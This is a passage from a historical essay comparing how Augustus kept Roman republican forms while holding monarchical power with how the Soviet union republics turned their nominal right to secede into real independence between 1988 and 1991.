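Julius Caesar ignored most of these limits. After winning a civil war, he took the dictatorship for ten years and then for life, and accepted a golden chair in the Senate house and a statue beside those of the old kings. Senators, including some of his closest associates, stabbed him to death in 44 BC. His adopted heir, Octavian, then shared emergency powers with two other generals, Mark Antony and Lepidus. A law gave the three men five years "to settle the republic" (Lane, *The Death of the Roman Republic?*, 2026). By 30 BC Octavian had removed Lepidus, defeated Antony and gained control of all the armies.

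### Powers without offices

Octavian, whom the Senate named Augustus in 27 BC, wanted a safer position than Caesar's. Winterling (2016), in *Monarchie oder Republik?*, sees Augustus's arrangements as an answer to Caesar's failure. From 23 BC, Augustus held the legal powers of several offices but usually left the offices and their honours to other senators.

| Date | Legal form | Gain in practice | What he gave up |
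|---|---|---|---|
| 31–23 BC | Consul, by election every year | Headed the government in Rome | Nothing, though repeated terms broke with custom |
| January 27 BC | Ten-year command over Spain, Gaul, Syria and Egypt | Most of the legions, and the choice of their generals | His emergency control, and the provinces with few troops |
| 23 BC | A tribune's power for life, and a command ranking above other governors' | A veto and the right to propose laws in Rome; authority over governors everywhere | The consulship |
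| 19 BC | A consul's power for life, or at least its outward signs | The standing of a consul in Rome without the office | The lifetime consulship that people had offered him |
| 12 BC | Chief priest, by election | Leadership of the state religion | About 24 years of waiting |

On 13 January 27 BC, Augustus told the Senate that he was handing everything back. Cassius Dio wrote the version of the speech that appears in his history, but the outcome is clear enough. The senators begged Augustus to stay, and he agreed to look after the provinces that still needed an army, promising to return them as they became peaceful. One of the Senate's first acts afterward was to double his bodyguard's pay. In 22 BC he returned Cyprus and southern Gaul, which had no legions, and about ten years later he took over Dalmatia when it needed troops.

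In 23 BC Augustus fell seriously ill, and Lane also places a conspiracy against him around this time. He resigned the consulship that summer. As a patrician, a member of one of the oldest noble families, he could not legally be a tribune, but the Senate could give him a tribune's power. It also let him keep his military command inside the city, where a governor normally lost his. Lane quotes the historian David Stockton's observation that Augustus gained all of these powers through due legal process. She compares this with what the legal scholar Kim Scheppele calls "autocratic legalism", in which a ruler uses lawful methods to escape the law's intended limits.

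Dio says that in 19 BC Augustus received a consul's power for life, along with twelve attendants carrying rods and a seat between the two consuls. Some historians think he received only the attendants and the seat. The difference may have mattered little, since he already commanded the armies and could veto anything in Rome.

Augustus wanted to be chief priest, but Lepidus held the post for life. Augustus forced Lepidus out of politics in 36 BC but let him keep the priesthood until he died, and then won the election to replace him. World History Encyclopedia's *The Principate of Augustus* says that the post gave Augustus control over all appointments of priests. The old rule therefore made him wait a long time, but he risked little by waiting, because Lepidus was living under watch in a seaside town and a chief priest commanded no soldiers.

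### A crowd that wanted a dictator

Rome suffered floods, disease and a food shortage in 22 BC. According to Dio, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they made Augustus dictator. Then people brought him the bundles of rods that marked a dictator's rank. He refused, and tore his clothes when they kept asking. In the *Res Gestae*, the record of his career that his heirs inscribed on bronze outside his tomb, Augustus says that both the people and the Senate offered him the dictatorship. He also says he turned down a consulship for life, but took charge of the grain supply and ended the shortage within days at his own expense.

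Augustus's refusal of the dictatorship is weak evidence of how much he would sacrifice to keep the old forms, because he probably gave up very little. According to Dio, he already had more power than any dictator and wanted to avoid the hatred that the title attracted. Antony had also passed a law abolishing the office after Caesar's murder.

The episode is more useful as evidence about who cared for the republican forms. Bagehot expected ordinary people to be the ones attached to old institutions, but ordinary Romans demanded that Augustus break with them. Senators had reason to object, because they competed for the offices that a permanent dictator would overshadow, and some senators had killed the last dictator. Augustus needed them to command his legions. This fits Boix and Svolik's argument about a dictator's allies better than it fits Bagehot's.

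Refusing the consulship caused Augustus more trouble. The voters kept one of the two places for 21 BC empty for him, and riots broke out when he would not take it. They kept a place empty again for 19 BC. That year Egnatius Rufus, who had become popular by running a private fire brigade, tried to stand for it. The only consul refused to accept him as a candidate, and people died in the fighting that followed. Augustus, returning from the East, named the second consul himself. The authorities soon executed Egnatius for plotting against Augustus. A few months later Augustus accepted the consular honours, perhaps partly to satisfy a crowd that wanted to see him at the head of the government.

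### How the elections ended

Augustus kept the elections going for the rest of his life. Suetonius, who wrote his biography about a century later, says that he canvassed voters with his favoured candidates and cast his own vote like anyone else. But he gradually tightened his control. A law of AD 5 gave selected senators and knights, the wealthy class just below the senators, the first vote on consuls and praetors, and the other voters probably followed their lead. When riots spoiled the elections of AD 7, he appointed all the magistrates himself, and from the next year he published a list of the candidates he recommended.

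Tacitus reports that in AD 14, just after Augustus died, the elections moved from the people's assembly to the Senate. Until then, he says, the emperor had settled the most important contests, but the voters had still decided some. Ordinary citizens only grumbled, and the senators were glad to be free of bribery and begging for votes. The new emperor, Tiberius, promised to recommend no more than four candidates whom the Senate could not reject.

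Lane cites Richard Talbert's finding that the assembly was still meeting to ratify election results in the early third century. The emperor Caligula gave the elections back to the people around AD 38, about 24 years after they had lost them. Dio says that the voters had by then lost the habit of acting as free citizens. The candidates usually arranged among themselves that there would be only as many of them as there were posts, and Caligula soon gave up.

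### What Augustus said he had given back

In chapter 34 of the *Res Gestae*, Augustus says that in 28 and 27 BC he transferred the *res publica* from his own power to the decision of the Senate and people. He claims that after that he surpassed everyone in *auctoritas* (influence) but had no more *potestas* (official power) than his colleagues in each office.

Winterling repeats the observation that the *Res Gestae* contains no open lie. Augustus's claim that he had no more legal power than his colleagues in each office shows how he managed this. As consul in 27 BC he had the same legal power as the other consul, his friend Agrippa. But after 23 BC he seldom held the offices to which his main powers belonged, so in most years there were no colleagues to compare him with. When he wanted a partner in the tribune's power, he asked the Senate for one and received Agrippa, and later Tiberius.

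It is less clear what Augustus said he had given back. *Res publica* could mean the traditional form of government, the state, public business or the country. The teaching guide *Did Augustus restore the Republic?* reports Alison Cooley's point that the passage may refer only to the provinces. Ovid's poem on the Roman calendar supports this reading, because it marks 13 January as the day when every province went back to the people. Augustus does not mention that most of the provinces with armies came straight back to him.

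One side of a gold coin from 28 BC shows Octavian sitting in a magistrate's chair and holding out a scroll. *Res Publica Restituta?* (Brown 2016) translates the inscription as saying that he "restored the laws and rights of the Roman people", though the abbreviated Latin could equally mean that he restored laws and rights *to* the people. The coin was made before the Senate meeting of January 27 BC, so the handover took more than a day, as the *Res Gestae* also implies. The inscription does not mention the *res publica*. It probably refers to the end of emergency rule, since in 28 BC Octavian cancelled the illegal measures of the triumvirate, the rule of the three generals.

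Historians have also disagreed about what Augustus meant by *auctoritas*. Many thought he meant the real basis of his rule, an influence above any office. In 2013 Gregory Rowe argued that they had made too much of one word, and that Augustus was referring only to his position as the first man on the Senate's roll. Augustus had received that position for life in 29 or 28 BC, which fits the chronology of chapter 34. If Rowe is right, the chapter is a list of honours and much weaker evidence of how Augustus justified his power.

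### Four readings of the same evidence

Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century German historian of Roman law, described the new order as a "dyarchy", a rule that the emperor and the Senate shared. Many later writers rejected this because the Senate obeyed the emperor. Winterling replies that Mommsen knew this, called the emperor's position almost unlimited in practice, and meant dyarchy as a description of the law. In law each emperor held an extraordinary magistracy that ended at his death, so his successor needed a new grant of powers. The Senate could also cancel a dead emperor's acts and condemn his memory. Mommsen could therefore accept chapter 34 of the Res Gestae nearly word for word. Winterling faults him for not explaining why law and power had separated, or why victorious generals still needed the law.

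Some historians doubted that the legal question was worth so much effort. Lacey (1974) thought that interest in it had declined, perhaps rightly, because the modern world was full of rulers who had won civil wars, and people put up with them for having ended the fighting.

Ronald Syme studied Augustus's appointments and saw him as the leader of a victorious party who rewarded its members. *The Roman Revolution* (1939), as Winterling summarises it, traced how "new men" from the towns of Italy, who owed their careers to the emperor and supported him, replaced the old senatorial families. On this reading, Augustus needed the consulships mainly as rewards for his supporters. Syme thought the titles themselves mattered little, writing that "names did not matter much" (quoted in Malloch 2022). But his own evidence makes this hard to accept completely, because the new men wanted to be consuls and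 senators and presumably wouldn't have been satisfied with posts that Augustus had just made up.

Fergus Millar (1973) thought there was little facade. He argued that the republican institutions had kept working through the triumvirate, so Augustus had no defunct system to restore in 27 BC. In his view, Augustus established a monarchy, and contemporaries saw it as one. Brown quotes Millar's summary that the new position was "superimposed on, but did not replace" the old institutions. The geographer Strabo, who lived under Augustus, wrote that the country had put him in charge of the government and made him master of war and peace for life. Cantor, in *Augustus and Auctoritas*, cites Cicero's earlier view that a state in which one man has permanent power is a monarchy even if it also has a senate.

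An inscription from Cyrene, in modern Libya, fits Millar's view but also complicates it. Augustus had given back the province, yet in 7 or 6 BC he issued an edict reforming its juries. He told the governors that they would do well to follow his rules until the Senate had considered the matter "or I myself find something better". He plainly expected them to obey, but he worded the order as advice and gave the Senate a chance to decide.

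Edwin Judge has a different objection to the usual account. According to the publisher's summary of his *The Failure of Augustus*, the idea that Augustus aimed to "restore the Republic" is a modern reconstruction, and when he spoke of the *res publica*, the phrase might be better translated as "country". The evidence for this is good. Lane cites John Rich's finding that only one surviving ancient text, a husband's epitaph for his wife, certainly speaks of Augustus restoring the *res publica*. In an inscription, the Senate thanked him for having preserved it, which implies that it had never ceased to exist. Suetonius says that Augustus twice considered giving up the *res publica*, after Antony's defeat and again during a long illness, but decided that it was too dangerous. If the illness was the one of 23 BC, then Suetonius must have thought that he had not given it up in 27.

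Judge goes further and argues that Augustus wanted to re-establish the competitive politics of the old nobility and was frustrated when he failed. The riots of 22 to 19 BC give this some support, since Augustus tried to leave the consulship to others and the voters would not let him. His later conduct is harder to reconcile with it, because he recommended candidates, added a preliminary vote by an elite and sometimes chose the magistrates himself. He may have wanted the nobles to compete with each other without being able to challenge him.

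Mommsen and Judge are probably right about what Augustus claimed in law, and Millar about what most people saw. None of the four explains very well why Augustus, whom everybody recognised as the ruler, kept going back to the Senate for his powers.

Winterling has the best answer. Augustus could not do without the republican offices, because Rome had no separate nobility of dukes and counts. A family became noble when one of its members became consul, and senators spoke in the order of the offices they had held. Abolishing the offices would have destroyed everyone's rank, including the emperor's own. It would also have left him without generals, because only senators of a certain rank, normally former praetors or consuls, could command the legions and govern most provinces. But the old system had no place for a permanent ruler, so Augustus gave up honours instead of power. He greeted senators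 as an equal, and they enjoyed distinctions that no longer gave them much power.

The republican offices restricted how Augustus ruled and whom he could employ, but he avoided the restriction where he thought the danger was greatest. He put a knight in charge of Egypt, which supplied much of Rome's grain, and banned senators from visiting without permission. Elsewhere he met the need for men of rank by increasing their number. From 5 BC, consuls usually resigned partway through the year so that others could take their places.

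Cases of the old institutions stopping him are harder to find. The surviving histories record no consul or tribune vetoing anything Augustus wanted, though they show him settling for less. Dio says that in 18 BC he hoped to cut the Senate to three hundred members but ended with six hundred because so many people resented the plan. Suetonius says that protests forced him to soften the penalties in his marriage law and delay it for three years. In both cases he was giving way to the wealthy men who staffed his government, and he might have had to do the same if he had called himself king. Amy Russell, whose 2025 chapter Lane quotes, places the real change in political culture, because the magistracies survived but their holders learned to defer to his informal influence.

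### The Senate without an emperor

On 24 January AD 41, officers of the imperial guard murdered Caligula, who had no adult heir. Josephus, who gives the fullest account, says the consuls called the Senate to the Capitol and moved the public money there. The city troops, a smaller force than the guard, had sided with the consuls, who gave them the watchword "liberty". On Mommsen's theory, the emperor's powers had died with Caligula, so the Senate was now the lawful government. It had magistrates, money, several thousand soldiers and a legal claim, more than the kings and emperors in the Asian revivals had at the start.

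The Senate held out for less than two days. Guardsmen found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding in the palace and took him to their camp, where he promised each of them 15,000 sesterces, several years' pay. Some senators argued for a republic, while others proposed themselves as emperor. When the consuls called another meeting before dawn the next day, only about a hundred senators came. The city troops outside shouted for a single ruler and then went over to Claudius. Josephus says that ordinary people also preferred an emperor, because they saw him as protection against the senators' greed.

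Control of wages and weapons decided the outcome, as the screen view predicts. But the Senate's failure also fits the constable's calculation in Ostrey. The guard had one candidate, while the senators offered several possible emperors and a form of government that almost nobody alive had seen working. The Senate then gave up and voted Claudius the usual powers.

Augustus had caused part of the succession problem, because he could leave his fortune to an heir in his will but not an office that did not legally exist. He therefore gave his heir powers early, and by AD 14 Tiberius already held a tribune's power and a command equal to Augustus's. That worked when the emperor planned ahead and his heir lived long enough, but otherwise the soldiers chose the next emperor. The lack of a succession rule was probably the greatest harm the old forms did to the emperors, though hereditary kingdoms have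 fought wars over the succession too.

The legions in Egypt proclaimed Vespasian emperor on 1 July AD 69, and the Senate voted him his powers in December, after his supporters had captured Rome. A bronze tablet in Rome preserves the end of a law that confirmed these powers. It allowed him to make treaties with whomever he wished, call the Senate together and recommend candidates for office. It exempted him from the laws that had not applied to Augustus, Tiberius and Claudius, and let him do whatever he judged to be in the interest of the state, as those three emperors could. It also made everything he had done before the law as valid as if the people had ordered it.

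If the drafters of the AD 70 law were right about Augustus, he eventually had legal permission to do nearly anything, and the question of whether the law bound him no longer arises. They seem to have been careful about precedents, citing Augustus, Tiberius and Claudius for some powers, only Claudius for extending the city's sacred boundary, and nobody for recommending candidates. But they were writing more than fifty years after Augustus died, for a new ruler who needed respectable predecessors, and no source from Augustus's lifetime mentions such a grant. Historians still disagree about the clause's age and scope. The clause is safer evidence for AD 70, when the emperor's formal powers had come to nearly match his real ones, than for Augustus's reign.

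Vespasian counted his reign from the day the legions proclaimed him, so he evidently did not think the Senate had made him emperor. He still had a law passed granting his powers. Its drafters did not cite Nero as a precedent because the Senate had declared him a public enemy in 68, as his guard deserted him. They also left out Caligula, although Claudius had stopped the Senate from formally condemning him.

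## How the Soviet republics' paper rights became usable

When Caligula died, the Roman Senate had a legal claim to govern but no common plan and few soldiers. In 1988 the fifteen Soviet union republics had no soldiers, but they had salaried officials, settled boundaries, well-known names, and a legal right to secede that had appeared in three successive constitutions. By the end of 1991 all fifteen were independent states.

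The federation dated from a quarrel between Lenin and Stalin in 1922. The Red Army had by then retaken much of the old Russian Empire, including Ukraine and Georgia, which had declared independence after the revolution. Stalin wanted these countries to join Russia as autonomous regions. Georgian communists protested, and Lenin insisted on a union in which Russia would be one of several equal members. In December 1922 Russia, Ukraine, Belorussia and a Transcaucasian federation (Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan) signed a treaty founding the Soviet Union.

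### Two chains of command

The first Union constitution, in 1924, gave each republic the right to leave freely. Article 6 added that nobody could limit or cancel this right unless every republic agreed, according to the translation in Neodemocracy's *The Constitution (Basic Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2018). The 1936 constitution kept the right to secede and barred any change to a republic's territory without its consent, as the text in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Stalin Constitution* shows. The last constitution, available from Bucknell University as *Constitution (Fundamental Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977), called each union republic a sovereign state and let it have its own constitution, make treaties and exchange ambassadors with foreign countries.

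Even on paper, the republics could decide little for themselves. Article 73 of the 1977 constitution reserved defence, state security, the economic plan, the budget, prices and wages for the Union. Article 74 gave Union law priority over any republic law that conflicted with it.

The Communist Party had its own hierarchy and was a single organisation, not a federation, with the republics' parties as its branches. Its rules, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Constitution of the Communist Party of the USSR* (1925), required members to submit to its decisions. Party committees kept lists of important jobs, called the *nomenklatura*, and nobody could take a listed job without the committee's approval.

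| Matter | State structure | Party structure |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership of a republic | An elected assembly (the Supreme Soviet) and its ministers | A first secretary whom Moscow had approved |
| Choice of deputies | Voters | Party committees, which normally put up one candidate per seat |
| Change of borders | Needed the republic's consent | Party leaders in Moscow decided, and the republic then consented |
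| Leaving | A right of every union republic | No branch could leave |

The transfer of Crimea shows how the Party and state structures worked together. In January 1954 the Party leadership in Moscow decided to move the peninsula from Russia to Ukraine. State bodies in both republics then gave the required consent, and the Union's Supreme Soviet approved the change.

The Party worked much like the Improvement Society in Ostrey, which decided on Monday what the council would vote for on Tuesday, but it did not hide its role. Article 6 of the 1977 constitution (Bucknell University copy) made the Party the "leading and guiding force" of society and the nucleus of every state organisation. An informed reader could therefore work out who decided, as Dicey thought possible in Britain. But no rule required the Party to give up power if it lost public support.

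### Stalin's three conditions

In November 1936 Stalin told a congress that the new constitution should keep the republics' right to secede (Stalin 1936). Someone had proposed deleting it because no republic wanted to leave. Stalin agreed that none did, but said that deleting it would violate the voluntary nature of the Union.

Stalin used the right to secede to explain which peoples should have a union republic. A republic had to lie on the Union's outer border, because one surrounded by Soviet territory would have nowhere to go if it seceded. The people it was named after had to form a more or less compact majority. It also needed more than about a million inhabitants, since a smaller state could not defend itself. Otherwise, he said, the right might become a "meaningless scrap of paper". A people that failed any of these tests could have only an autonomous republic inside a union republic,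 with no right to leave. This ruled out a union republic for the Volga Tatars, although Stalin considered them more developed than the Kazakhs, who got one.

Stalin probably did not expect anyone to use the right. The police were about to begin a mass terror that killed many of the republics' leaders. He also did not apply his conditions strictly. In the 1939 census Kazakhs were well under half of Kazakhstan's population, partly because so many had died in the famine of the early 1930s. In 1940 he created a Karelo-Finnish union republic with fewer than a million people, of whom Karelians and Finns were a small minority. His successors demoted it to an autonomous republic in 1956. The conditions still mattered, because the republics that he and his successors recognized as union republics became the new states in 1991.

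### What the republics did before they had power

The republics lacked independent power, but they still mattered, and their effects built up over decades. *The USSR as a Communal Apartment* (Slezkine 2016, first published in 1994) describes the Soviet Union as the first state to build a federation out of ethnic territories and classify all its citizens by nationality. Slezkine compares it to a shared flat. *Soviet Nationality Issues Live On in Modern Russia* (Golubock 2013) explains that each recognised people has its own room in this flat. In the 1920s the Party promoted local people to official posts and provided teaching in local languages. The historian Terry Martin called the result an "affirmative action empire".

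In the 1930s the authorities closed most of the small national districts and minority schools. But according to Slezkine, they told peoples who already had republics to work harder at building distinct national cultures. The state thus concentrated its support on fewer nations, each with its own writers' union, publishing houses, university and, in time, academy of sciences. Russia, however, had no academy or Communist Party of its own until the last years of the Union, because the central institutions served it.

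Brubaker (1994), in *Nationhood and the national question in the Soviet Union and post-Soviet Eurasia*, distinguishes two ways the state made nationality official. It gave nations territory, and it gave each person a nationality. From 1932 internal passports recorded this personal nationality, which people inherited from their parents wherever they lived. It could affect university admission. Georgians usually had an advantage in Georgia, while Jews often faced discrimination everywhere. The two systems did not match, since in 1989 more than 73 million people, a quarter of the population, lived outside their nation's territory or belonged to a people that had none.

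Brubaker argues that most Western specialists were wrong to dismiss the republics as a facade. The government punished nationalists, and Stalin deported whole peoples, but the state never abolished the republics as a system, took nationality out of passports or stopped local elites from making careers at home. In Brubaker's view, the republics' claim to sovereignty was a fiction for most of Soviet history, but their staffs, schools and borders were real. Their elites learned to see politics as a matter between nations with territories.

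Local leaders also became harder to remove. *Soviet Federalism and Ethnic Mobilization* (Roeder, 1991) reports that the first secretaries of the union republics had held their posts for an average of 4.5 years on 1 January 1960, 8.7 years by 1970 and 12 years by 1980. Roeder treats these officials as part of the Soviet strategy for managing nationalities. They kept their republics quiet and in return controlled jobs, university places and a share of the investment. That gave them a reason to defend their republics' institutions even though they had no wish to secede.

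Moscow twice set off protests by interfering with these arrangements. In 1978 officials drafted a new constitution for Georgia without the clause making Georgian the state language. Thousands protested in Tbilisi, and the authorities put the clause back. In December 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, replaced the Kazakh who had led Kazakhstan for over twenty years with a Russian from outside the republic. Young Kazakhs rioted in the capital, and troops suppressed them. No law required the first secretary to be Kazakh, but people had come to expect it, and in 1989 Gorbachev gave the post to Nursultan Nazarbayev, a Kazakh.

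The Georgian case counts against the view that the Soviet constitutions were only a screen, since the Party gave way over a clause in one of them. But the concession was about language, and Moscow gave up very little by making it.

### Estonia and Lithuania use their assemblies

In 1988 Gorbachev was allowing more open debate and preparing competitive elections. That June he approved replacing Estonia's unpopular Party leader with Vaino Väljas, who was willing to work with a new mass movement, the Popular Front. In the autumn Moscow published constitutional amendments that many Estonians thought would weaken the republics. On 16 November the Estonian Supreme Soviet voted 258 to 1 to declare Estonia sovereign. It also decided that new Union laws would take effect in Estonia only after Estonian authorities registered them, which contradicted Article 74 of the Soviet constitution. Ten days later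 the Union's leadership declared this void, but the Estonians did not withdraw it.

Voters had chosen these deputies in 1985 from a ballot with one approved candidate for each seat. For decades the assembly's role had been to approve what the Party had already decided, but the same deputies now used its formal powers against Moscow. They did so before control of soldiers, money or police had changed hands, which is hard to explain under the screen view. The Party leader in Estonia now sided with the deputies, so a defender of that view could argue that control of appointments had changed. But Moscow had appointed him and could still have removed him. The main change was in what deputies expected to happen to them if they disobeyed.

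Elected bodies then became usable in the same way. In March 1989 voters chose a new Soviet Congress of People's Deputies, and the Lithuanian movement Sąjūdis won 36 of Lithuania's 42 seats. In December the Lithuanian Communist Party split from the Soviet one, though no branch was supposed to be able to. In March 1990 the Congress amended Article 6 of the constitution, ending the Party's monopoly on power. Most republics held competitive elections to their own assemblies that spring.

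The amendment of Article 6 removed the rule that had placed the Party hierarchy above the state hierarchy. Hughes (2017) argues in *Federalism in Eastern Europe during and after Communism* that vague phrases about sovereign republics had no effect while a single party made the decisions, but acquired political force when the system loosened. When the Party and the republic gave conflicting instructions, officials had once known which to follow, but by 1990 many did not.

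On 11 March 1990 Lithuania's new parliament voted 124 to 0, with six abstentions, to re-establish the Lithuanian state. The deputies did not use the right to secede, because they held that the Soviet Union had annexed Lithuania illegally in 1940 and that Lithuania had therefore never lawfully joined. They briefly restored the prewar constitution of 1938, then replaced it with a provisional one that kept much of the Soviet republic's structure, including most of its offices. Gorbachev declared the act invalid and cut off most of Lithuania's oil and gas in April. The blockade ended that summer, after the parliament agreed to suspend its declaration during talks.

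### A law on how to leave

Until 1990 the constitution gave a right to secede but no way of doing it. Three weeks after the Lithuanian vote, the Union adopted a law that set one out. An English version survives as *Law of the Union of the Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990). A republic had to take these steps:

1. Hold a referendum in which at least two-thirds of all eligible voters, and not only of those who turned out, chose to leave.
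2. Count the votes separately in any autonomous unit, whose people could choose to stay in the Soviet Union, and in any area where another ethnic group formed the majority.
3. Submit the result to the Supreme Soviet of the Union and then to the Congress of People's Deputies, which would set a transition of up to five years.
4. Settle property, borders and other matters during that transition, and pay the moving costs of citizens who wanted to leave.
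5. Hold another referendum in the last year if a tenth of the voters asked for it. The secession would lapse unless two-thirds of all eligible voters supported it again.

If a first referendum failed, the republic would have to wait ten years to try again.

The threshold of two-thirds of eligible voters was harder to reach than it looks. At 80 per cent turnout, 83 per cent of those voting had to choose to leave. Four republics later held independence votes outside this procedure, and their results show what the threshold would have meant in practice.

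| Republic | Date | Turnout | Yes, of votes cast | Yes, of all eligible | Enough under the 1990 law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | February 1991 | 84.7% | 90.2% | 76.5% | Yes |
| Latvia | March 1991 | 87.6% | 73.7% | 64.5% | No |
| Estonia | March 1991 | 82.9% | 77.8% | 64.5% | No |
| Ukraine | December 1991 | 84.2% | 90.3% | 76.0% | Yes |

Estonia and Latvia would have failed by about two percentage points and had to wait until 2001. In Estonia, the law would also have required a separate count in Narva, where most people spoke Russian. Lithuania would have had to negotiate over any land that did not belong to it when it joined. This would have put the port of Klaipėda at risk, because Germany held it in 1940.

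The law was therefore probably meant to prevent secession, or at least to make it too slow and expensive to be attractive. It also arguably contradicted the constitution, which gave republics the right to leave "freely" and protected their borders from change without their consent. The law had some justification, since a country dividing an army, a currency and a power grid needs a transition, and minorities such as Russians in Narva or Abkhaz in Georgia also had an interest in the outcome. But the Union had gone 66 years without a secession procedure and wrote one only when Lithuania was already leaving.

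Most of the republics ignored the law. Armenia said it would comply and held its referendum in September 1991, but events were by then moving so fast that it declared independence two days later without waiting for a transition.

### Russia declares itself sovereign

Russia, the largest republic, did the most damage to the Union. Voters elected a new Russian Congress of People's Deputies in March 1990, and in May it chose Boris Yeltsin, a former Moscow Party chief whom Gorbachev had demoted, as its chairman. On 12 June it declared Russia sovereign by 907 votes to 13 and gave Russian laws priority over Union laws on Russian territory. Many communist deputies voted in favour, sharing a widespread belief that Russia was subsidising the other republics.

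Declaring priority was easy, and several other republics had done it, but Russia had about half the Union's people, most of its oil, and most of the headquarters of its ministries, army and security police. Brubaker describes Russia as both one republic among fifteen, allied with the others against the centre, and a possible new centre that could take over the old one's offices. Union officials in Moscow could switch to serving Russia without moving to a new workplace.

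By the end of 1990 every union republic had declared sovereignty or independence, in what journalists called the "parade of sovereignties". A "war of laws" followed, in which a factory manager or tax official could receive valid-looking orders from two governments. In the dispute over the 1991 budget, Russia refused to pay the Union anything close to what it asked for. The Union was in a position like that of Dicey's ministers who lose the annual Acts on tax and spending, except that a lower government was cutting off its funds.

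Gorbachev answered by encouraging Russia's own internal republics. A law of April 1990 raised the status of autonomous republics closer to that of union republics, and many of them soon declared sovereignty too. Sakha, or Yakutia, did so in September 1990 as part of Russia, and also claimed ownership of its natural resources, as *Between Appeasement and Coercion* describes. Yeltsin went further than Gorbachev, telling the autonomous republics to take as much sovereignty as they could swallow.

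The central government could still use force. On 13 January 1991 Soviet troops attacked the television tower in Vilnius and killed fourteen people. Yeltsin went to Tallinn and appealed to Russian soldiers not to fire on civilians. His legal position mattered because he could speak to those soldiers as the elected head of the republic most of them came from.

### The referendum, the coup and the end of the Union

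In March 1991 Gorbachev held a referendum on keeping the Union as a renewed federation of equal sovereign republics. About 76 per cent of voters said yes, but six republics (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova) refused to organise the vote, and others added questions that weakened the result. Ukrainians voted to keep the Union, and about 80 per cent also voted to join it on the basis of their own declaration of sovereignty. Russians approved an elected presidency for their republic, and in June they chose Yeltsin as president.

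That spring Gorbachev and the leaders of nine republics had agreed to negotiate a looser treaty, and some of them were due to sign it on 20 August. On 18 August a group of senior officials had Gorbachev confined to his holiday house in Crimea, and the next day they announced a state of emergency. The group included the heads of the KGB, the army and the police, who together commanded almost every armed man in the country.

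The coup failed in three days. Yeltsin declared it illegal and decreed that Union officials on Russian territory now answered to him. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament, some army units changed sides, and special forces did not storm the building. The plotters also hesitated, so Yeltsin's office was one of several causes of the failure. But his office gave unsure officers a leader to obey who had just been elected by millions. If the only alternative to the generals had been a crowd, fewer officers might have refused orders. Several other republics' leaders waited to see who would win.

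The Party did not survive the coup. Yeltsin suspended its activity in Russia on 23 August, and the next day Gorbachev resigned as its general secretary. *Soviet Federalism and the Breakup of the USSR (2007)* attributes the earlier "dummy federalism" to the Party's centralised dictatorship. With the Party gone, only the republics' governments, and a central government that depended on them, still had staff, money and a claim to obedience. Estonia, Latvia, Ukraine and most of the rest declared independence within weeks. Some of their leaders were lifelong communist officials who may have wanted mainly to keep their posts.

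On 1 December Ukrainians voted for independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus met at a hunting lodge in the Belovezha forest and signed an agreement declaring that the Soviet Union was ceasing to exist. They claimed the authority to do this as surviving founders under the treaty of 1922. The fourth signatory, the Transcaucasian federation, had disappeared in 1936, when the new constitution split it into three republics.

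This argument was legally doubtful. Gorbachev objected that although any republic could leave, three leaders could not decide the future of the whole state. The constitutions adopted since 1922 had arguably replaced the treaty, and none of them let the founders dissolve the Union. But the argument meant that Yeltsin did not have to claim that Russia was seceding, which would have been odd for the republic that held the Union's capital, and that nobody had to follow the secession procedure of April 1990. On 21 December eight more republics joined the agreement, and on 25 December Gorbachev resigned as president.

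### Recognition for Turkmenistan and not for Chechnya

Other governments recognised the republics quickly once Russia had agreed to let them go. The states that emerged from colonial empires in Latin America and Africa had mostly kept their old administrative boundaries, and Western governments applied the same approach to the union republics. The Baltic states had an even stronger claim, because the United States and many others had never recognised their annexation.

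Popular demand for independence did not decide who received it. In the March 1991 referendum, more than 90 per cent of voters in Turkmenistan chose to keep the Union, but it became a recognised state. That October, tens of thousands of Tatars gathered in Kazan to protest because Tatarstan's government would not declare independence (Gorenburg 2003, *Minority Ethnic Mobilization in Russia*). Tatarstan stayed in Russia and eventually signed a treaty with it.

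Dzhokhar Dudaev, a former Soviet air force general, took power in Chechnya after the August coup and declared independence on 1 November 1991. His government controlled its territory for three years, until Russia invaded, and for most of that time it arguably had more effective power at home than some recognised states did. Chechens were also a majority in the Chechen-Ingush republic, while Kazakhs made up only about 40 per cent of Kazakhstan's population in 1989. But the 1977 constitution listed the Chechen-Ingush republic as an autonomous republic within Russia and gave such republics no right to leave. Chechens argued that the laws of 1990 had raised their status, though hardly any government agreed.

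The Chechen-Ingush republic nearly met Stalin's conditions for union republic status. In 1989 it had about 1.3 million people, most of them Chechen. But its only border outside Russia was with Georgia, which was Soviet territory until 1991, so it did not meet his requirement of an external border until the Union broke up.

Chechnya's rank was probably not the only reason it failed to win recognition. Russia had accepted the departure of Ukraine and the others but refused to give up Chechnya, and foreign governments did not want to quarrel with a nuclear power over it. But the ranks set in 1936 also help to explain Russia's refusal, because they gave Yeltsin a line at which he could stop conceding. If Chechnya could leave, so could Tatarstan and Sakha, and there was no obvious place to stop after them.

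### Putin's time bomb

Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, has blamed the Soviet breakup on the right to secede. In a July 2021 essay on Russians and Ukrainians, he wrote that the Bolsheviks had planted a "time bomb" in the foundations of the state by including that right in the 1924 constitution. The bomb went off, he argued, once the Communist Party no longer acted as a safety mechanism. In a speech three days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he said that Lenin had created modern Ukraine.

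Brubaker agrees with Putin that the right to secede, long dismissed as a fiction, helped decisively to break up the Union, and Hughes agrees that the Party made the real decisions. But Brubaker gives equal weight to the republics' borders, legislatures, officials and names. The breakup in 1991 fits his account better than Putin's, because Lithuania rejected the right to secede as the basis for its independence and the Belovezha agreement relied on the treaty of 1922. Even without Article 72, which granted that right, the fifteen republics would still have had their own parliaments and ministers.

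The claim about Lenin has two further problems. First, Lenin had opposed federalism for years and, according to Brubaker, accepted it because he thought it was needed to win back the borderlands after the revolution. Cultural Survival's *After the Breakup Roots of Soviet Dis-Union* also calls it a compromise to bring Ukraine, Georgia and others into the Union. Brubaker thinks Lenin was right that federalism would help to restore the state but wrong that it would be temporary. Without the concession, Moscow might have had to hold those countries by force alone, or might have lost some of them in the 1920s. Second, Stalin could have removed the clause in 1936, when he had far more control than Lenin ever did, but he defended it.

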